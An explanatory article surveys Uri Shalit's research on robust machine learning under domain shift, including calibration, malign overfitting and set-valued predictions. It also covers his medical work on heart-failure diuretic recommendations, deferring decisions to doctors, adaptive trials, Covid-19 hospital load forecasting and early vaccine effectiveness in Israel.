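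To see why, suppose that a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour matches 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another of equal size. A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time across the two, so it looks better than one that uses only shape. But it can't be calibrated in both domains, because the same prediction would need a confidence of 90% in one and 80% in the other. The shape classifier can output 75% and be calibrated in both. In a new domain where colour matches only 10% of the time, the colour classifier's accuracy drops to 10%, while the shape classifier's stays at 75%.

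The paper distinguishes three kinds of feature. When the label is lung cancer, smoking is a cause of the label. Infections visible on an X-ray are effects of it that look the same in every hospital. Marks that technicians put on X-rays are spurious, because their link to the disease varies between hospitals. The main theorem covers a linear classifier whose features are all effects of the label and follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many training domains as there are spurious features, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero, unless the domains line up by an unlikely coincidence. It is then also calibrated in every new domain of the same kind. A companion theorem for predicting a number includes features that cause the label, and shows that calibration forces the model to give them their true weights.

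These conditions are demanding. A problem with 1,000 spurious features would need more than 2,000 training domains. The proofs also assume that each domain has unlimited data, that there are no hidden variables and that the domain does not directly influence the label. The last assumption fails, for example, if one hospital's patients have more cancer for reasons that the features do not capture. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a model that gives everyone the average risk can be calibrated but useless. Wald and colleagues described the theory as motivation for their practical methods, not a full justification.

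The simplest of these methods takes the models that are accurate enough and chooses the one with the lowest calibration error across the training domains. On coloured handwritten digits, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test set, this error correlated at −0.92 with test accuracy. Other methods adjust a trained model's probabilities to improve calibration, either on the pooled data or in the worst training domain. The most involved method, CLOvE, retrains the top layers of a network with a penalty for calibration error in each domain. The table gives accuracy in percent on three tasks from WILDS, a collection of real datasets for testing models in new conditions.

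| Task | Ordinary training | Adjusted on pooled data | Adjusted for the worst domain | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tumour tissue, unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Toxic comments, across demographic groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

The satellite task gives the clearest support for the idea, because adjusting on pooled data did almost nothing and the gain came from the methods that treat domains separately. On toxic comments, most of the gain came from the pooled adjustment, which ignores domains. The tumour results are less certain because the four runs of ordinary training varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 5 for CLOvE.

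### Why a perfect fit can rule out invariance

Large neural networks can often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data from the same source, which researchers call benign overfitting. A perfect fit is a problem for penalties like CLOvE, because a network that gives every training example the right label with near certainty looks calibrated in every training domain, whatever features it uses. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that the problem is not limited to any particular penalty.

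They studied linear classifiers with data from two domains and more features than examples. Each example x with label y, which is +1 or −1, has the form

x = y · μ_c + y · θ · μ_s + noise

Here μ_c is the core signal, which is the same everywhere, and μ_s is the spurious one. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and direction of the spurious signal in each domain. A robust classifier has to work for every θ, including values that reverse the signal. The theorem states that for some settings of this problem, three things hold together, each with at least 99% probability:

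- A two-stage method finds a classifier whose error is as low as desired in every domain.
- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, fits the training data perfectly.
- Any method that fits the training data perfectly, with some margin to spare, has an error of at least 50% in the worst domain, which is no better than a coin toss.

Robust perfect fits do exist in these settings, since a classifier that uses only the core signal can also fit the data perfectly, but no method can identify one from the data. With so many features, the part of a classifier that lies outside the combinations of training examples has almost no effect on its predictions. The rest is effectively a weighted sum of those examples. To fit all the examples from the larger domain, the classifier must put enough weight on them, which also adds their spurious signal. Once that signal contributes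 as much as the core signal, some value of θ makes it cancel the core signal completely.

The two-stage method avoids this by giving up the perfect fit. It trains one classifier per domain on half the data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, requiring that positive examples get the same average score in both domains. Because this second stage sets only two numbers, it cannot memorise its data. If θ is 1 in the first domain and −½ in the second, giving the second classifier twice the weight of the first cancels the spurious signals and adds up the core ones.

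In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, five existing methods for learning invariant models did better than ordinary training when there were few features. Their advantage faded as the number of features grew and the models began to fit the training data perfectly. The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed birds across backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the model began to fit perfectly. With the two-stage method, the penalty still reduced the gap at every number of features, by 20% on average.

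The theorem proves that bad cases exist, not that every perfectly fitted model is fragile. It applies most broadly when one domain has far fewer examples than the other. With balanced data, it can require a spurious signal that is much stronger than the core one and nearly absent from the second domain. It also covers only linear models. Wald and colleagues argue that a method that fails in such a simple case is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. They expect the result to extend to non-linear models but did not prove it. They advise imposing invariance on data that the model has not already fitted.

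### Predicting a set of labels

Sometimes no single prediction is good in every domain, and a model that uses only stable features may be too inaccurate to be useful. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) let the model predict a set of labels instead of just one. A diagnostic system might return two possible diseases for one patient and a single disease for another. For each domain, they measure how often the set misses each true label and use the highest of these rates. They try to keep that rate below a chosen limit in as many domains as possible while making the sets as small as possible, because a model could otherwise meet the limit by always listing every disease.

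They then asked when success in the training domains carries over to new ones. If domains can differ in any way at all, the answer is discouraging: with two or more features, no number of training domains gives a general guarantee, even for linear models. A guarantee becomes possible if the features for each label are Gaussian and the shape of their spread is the same in every domain, apart from its overall size. A linear model that meets the limit in every training domain will then, with high probability, miss it in at most a share ε of new ones. The number of training domains needed grows in proportion to

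|Y|² · (d + log(|Y|/δ)) / ε²

where |Y| is the number of labels, d the number of features and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With two labels, ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5,500, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. Few collections of hospital data could supply that many hospitals, but the authors also have in mind cases where each patient is a domain, with records from many visits. They developed a practical training method as well, which balances coverage against the size of the sets, and tested it on several WILDS datasets.

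## What has his work done in medicine?

Most of Shalit's medical work consists of methods that he and his colleagues tested on past records or in simulations. The fullest attempt to turn those methods into advice for doctors is a 2025 study with cardiologists at Rambam, on heart-failure patients whose kidneys begin to fail in hospital. Using the records of patients treated between 2004 and 2015, the team estimated that following a model's advice would roughly double how much kidney function patients recover within a week. No doctor in the study acted on the model's advice.

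### Choosing a question that the records can answer

Acute heart failure makes fluid build up in the body, so doctors give diuretics, which make the kidneys remove more of it. If the kidneys then start to fail, doctors have no clear guideline for choosing the dose. A high dose still relieves the buildup but can leave too little fluid in the blood vessels to supply the kidneys, while a low dose spares the kidneys but may leave too much fluid in the body.

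Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, look for problems that clear guidelines don't already settle. Where guidelines are clear, doctors treat similar patients alike, so the records contain almost nothing about the alternative treatment. The method adapts the "target trial" of the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would ideally have run and then imitate it with records. Gutman and colleagues also specify the system they would like to build, including who would use it, for which patients, when and with what information. It should advise on a single decision with few options and an outcome that doctors consider meaningful. If the data can't support such a system, the researchers have to change the question or stop.

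After several months of discussions and visits to the wards, the team settled on the following:

- **Patients:** people admitted mainly for heart failure whose creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rises more than 0.3 mg/dl above its level at admission.
- **Decision:** whether to reduce the diuretic dose in the next 48 hours, or to keep or raise it.
- **Outcome:** how much of the rise in creatinine has gone by the last test within a week.

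If a patient's creatinine goes from 1.0 to 1.5 and then falls to 1.2, the patient has recovered 60% of the rise. If it rises above 1.5 instead, the score is negative.

The hospital's data covered 12,027 visits by 6,940 patients, and 2,157 stays met the definition. Keeping the dose and raising it are different treatments, so grouping them violates one of the study's own conditions. The team defends the grouping because both choices prioritize the heart, and it plans an analysis with three options.

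### From confounders to a policy

The researchers then asked the doctors what they take into account. People weigh only a limited number of factors when they decide, so asking them should identify most confounders, though it may miss unconscious influences. The hospital's records included every factor the doctors named. The models used about 200 variables from before the decision, including laboratory results, earlier admissions and other medicines.

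A separate model estimates each patient's chance of having the dose kept or raised. The system makes no recommendation if that chance is below 21% or above 90%, because too few similar patients had one of the two treatments.

Before using the real outcomes, the team simulated outcomes for the same patients and treatments, so that it knew which policy was best. On this test, where lower scores were better, the doctors' actual choices scored −0.08, the best possible policy −0.52, and a policy from ridge regression, a linear method, −0.43. This showed that the sample was large enough for ridge regression to find a good policy when the effects were linear, which favours that method.

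With the real outcomes, most of the methods fitted one model per treatment and recommended the treatment with the better predicted outcome. The researchers held back 530 stays for testing. One can score a policy on these stays by taking the patients who received the treatment it recommends and giving more weight to those who were less likely to receive it. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of receiving that treatment counts as four patients. A "doubly robust" estimate combines these weights with predicted outcomes, so that an error in either the model of treatment chances or the model of outcomes affects the score less. Where the system makes no recommendation, the score uses the patient's actual outcome.

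| Policy | Recovery, doubly robust estimate | Recovery, weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Reduce everyone's dose | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| Causal forest | 28.8% | 28.4% |
| What the doctors did | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| BART | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Keep or raise everyone's dose | 13.4% | 13.3% |

### How solid is the estimated gain?

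When the team resampled the test data 10,000 times, ridge regression beat the doctors 9,972 times and XGBoost did so 9,850 times. But a simple rule of reducing everyone's dose did about as well, and neither model was significantly better than it.

The case for using a model therefore depends on heart outcomes. In a second analysis, which measured readmissions for heart failure within 30 days, reducing everyone's dose looked worse than current care, and ridge regression did about as badly. XGBoost looked better than current care on both outcomes, which makes it the more promising candidate despite its lower kidney score. This analysis is weaker than the first because patients who died within the 30 days could not be readmitted, and readmission may have its own confounders.

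The size of the gain is also uncertain. The nine learned policies ranged from 20% to 46%, and the doubling comes from the two that did best on the test data, which probably overstates their performance. Gutman and colleagues treat weak agreement between methods about who benefits as a warning sign, and in their data the correlation was positive but small.

The main results also assume no hidden confounding. In a more cautious version, the system gives no advice if hidden confounding could reverse the estimated effect. Even when hidden factors were allowed to shift the odds of treatment by only about 11% (a Λ of 1.1), the system withheld advice from about three in ten of the remaining test patients.

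Gutman and colleagues report no prospective trial. They say the "ultimate test" would be a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the recommendations. Such a trial would need a live connection to the hospital's records. Shalit lists no decision-support tool in clinical use on his home page.

### When should a system leave the decision to a doctor?

The heart-failure system withholds advice when its estimate is uncertain, whether or not the doctor is likely to do better. In *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), Ghoummaid and Shalit proposed CARED, a method that also learns where doctors do well. A hidden confounder influenced the doctors' choices, so the doctors had information that is missing from the records. They can therefore make better decisions than any model could learn from the recorded features.

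CARED starts from the ranges that B-Learner gives for a patient's outcome with and without treatment, under an assumed limit on hidden confounding. If higher outcomes are better, it assigns these costs:

- Treat: highest plausible outcome without treatment − lowest plausible outcome with it
- Don't treat: highest plausible outcome with treatment − lowest plausible outcome without it
- Defer: lowest plausible outcome under the option the doctor rejected − recorded outcome

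For example, a patient's outcome might be between 1 and 5 without treatment and between 4 and 9 with it, where the true values are 2 without treatment and 6 with it. Treating has a penalty of 5 − 4 = 1, and not treating has a penalty of 9 − 1 = 8. If the doctor treated this patient, the recorded outcome is 6 and deferring to the doctor has a penalty of 1 − 6 = −5, so deferring has the lowest penalty. If the doctor did not treat the patient, the recorded outcome is 2 and deferring has a penalty of 4 − 2 = 2, so treating has the lowest penalty. A simpler rule that defers whenever the two ranges overlap would defer in both cases, leaving the patient untreated in the second.

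A new patient has no recorded choice or outcome, so a classifier has to learn which option has the lowest average penalty for people with the same features. If all those people had the outcomes in this example, CARED would defer if doctors treated more than one in seven of them. That is very generous to the doctors, since treating everyone would be best. Ghoummaid and Shalit also offer an "optimistic" version, which uses the highest plausible outcome to calculate the penalty for deferring. This version would defer only if doctors treated more than three in four.

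They proved that if the ranges contain a patient's true outcomes, the option with the smallest penalty is at least as good as both the doctor's choice and the simpler rule. The proof applies to each record separately, with the doctor's choice already known, so the guarantee is weaker for new patients. A second theorem limits the gap between the classifier's loss in training and its loss on new patients.

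Both experiments used simulated outcomes. In the first, CARED did better than the simulated expert at every assumed level of hidden confounding, while two earlier methods did so only when the assumed level was near the true one. The second used the premature infants of the IHDP benchmark, with one feature hidden. The simulated expert always chose correctly when the mother had worked during pregnancy, as in 59% of cases. CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of decisions, which suggests that it had learned when to defer to the expert. A hospital might therefore choose how many decisions to leave to its doctors, which is easier than guessing the level of hidden confounding.

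The method assumes that doctors will keep deciding deferred cases as they did before, although working with such a system could change their habits. It also can't be applied directly to a doctor whose past choices are not in the data. The penalty for deferring depends on single recorded outcomes, which can be a matter of luck. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases the probability of deferring on how much the two ranges overlap. Li, Liu and colleagues too tested their method on simulated and partly simulated data.

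### What do intensive-care staff want predicted?

Advice also has to address something doctors want to know. Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues, including Shalit and Eytan, studied this in intensive care in *Tell me something interesting* (2022), using qualitative and quantitative methods. They argue that most developers treat predicting an event as a goal in itself and pay little attention to clinicians' tasks and routines.

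They found that clinicians wanted predictions of different events, and over different timescales, from those in current practice. The useful timescale depended on whether staff could act on the prediction. For example, an accurate warning of a crisis two minutes away may leave no time to prevent it. Clinicians also worried about whether to trust these models and how developers evaluate them. The researchers based design recommendations on these findings but did not test whether a tool that followed them would help patients.

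### Trials that also learn whom to treat

Randomised trials avoid hidden confounding, but they often include too few women, older people or members of ethnic minorities to show how a drug works for them. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Noy Klein, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting a trial into two stages. The first is an ordinary randomised trial, and only its results count towards approval. In the second, researchers use a model to choose which patients to recruit and which treatment to give them, concentrating on patients whose results are expected to be most informative.

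They judge a trial design by how patients would fare after the trial, when patients would be treated under the policy learned from it if the drug passes and would get the old treatment if it fails. A second measure applies the same calculation to the worst-off group. Under both measures, the design must keep the usual limit on the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work.

Shalit and his co-authors simulated such a trial with records of patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between people. The records included the dose that doctors eventually found to be right for about 4,900 patients, so the researchers knew whether a high or a low dose suited each one. Each simulated trial had 400 patients, with the first 200 randomised.

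| Design | Right dose, all patients | Right dose, worst-off group | Trials that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 76% | 57% | 100% |
| Fully randomised | 72% | 46% | 100% |
| Almost no randomised stage | 75% | 57% | 20% |

In the worst-off group, by race or sex, the policy from the ordinary trial chose the right dose slightly less often than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, and the two-stage design did only a little better. A first stage that is too short is another risk. In a fully synthetic test with 300 patients, randomising only the first 70 made the trial less likely to pass than an ordinary one, while randomising 150 raised the pass rate to 100%. The simulations also assume that each outcome is known immediately, but doctors needed weeks to find a patient's warfarin dose.

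### Forecasting hospital load in the pandemic

Shalit's Covid-19 model predicted how many beds hospitals would need. Unlike an estimated treatment effect, such a forecast can be compared with what happened. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting illness trajectory* (Roimi, Gutman and colleagues, 2021) used day-by-day records of all 2,703 people hospitalised with Covid-19 in Israel between 1 March and 2 May 2020. The Israeli health ministry funded the work.

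The model follows each patient through moderate, severe and critical illness and adds up the patients to forecast demand for beds. It needs only each patient's age, sex and daily clinical state. For groups of 330 patients, its average daily error was 4.7 beds in total and 1.7 in critical care. It also ranked patients by risk of dying. Comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died 96% of the time.

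These figures come from cross-validation within the first wave, so they don't show how well the model would work with later variants or treatments. Planners could use the model to compare scenarios for new admissions, and the team released the software. A later study, *Hospital load and increased COVID-19 related mortality in Israel*, applied a model built on that first-wave data to 22,636 patients hospitalised between July 2020 and January 2021. The model predicted deaths from patients' age, sex and condition on their first day, which gave the researchers a baseline for studying mortality when hospitals were under strain.

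### How well was vaccination working?

Israel began vaccinating against Covid in December 2020, and did so faster than any other country. In *How effective has the Covid vaccine been in Israel?*, published in The Spectator Australia on 21 January 2021, Shalit separated the vaccine's effect on individuals from its effect on the national epidemic. To estimate the effect on individuals, Israel's two largest health providers had compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people of similar age and health. They reported 33% to 66% fewer infections 14 days after the first dose. Shalit called these results "very preliminary".

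Nationally, he saw "no clear signal yet" of the vaccine's effect. Cases and hospitalisations had levelled off, but a lockdown two weeks earlier could explain that. He suggested that the effect might need more time to appear, that areas with more infections had lower vaccination rates, or that the vaccine might be less effective than hoped, perhaps because of new variants. He saw no need for alarm and hoped to see signs of a national effect within a week or two.

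On 24 January, Fortune (2021) reported an analysis by the health provider Maccabi in which raw figures for infections and hospitalisations were both down about 60% from their peak two days after the second dose. *How effective has Israel's Covid-19 vaccine roll-out been?* (Vock, 2021) reported that by 15 February hospitalisation rates were falling in vaccinated groups relative to groups less likely to have had the vaccine. That comparison is better evidence than the national total, because the lockdown applied to both groups.

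In March, NIH (2021) described a study that matched 596,618 fully vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people and found the vaccine 94% to 96% effective across adult age groups. The lower figures in Shalit's article are consistent with this, since they were for people two weeks after a first dose. His concern about variants proved partly justified that summer. For 20 June to 17 July, when the delta variant was spreading, the health ministry estimated 39% protection against infection but 91% against severe illness, according to Fortune (2021). The ministry warned that differences in testing between vaccinated and unvaccinated people could have skewed the data.
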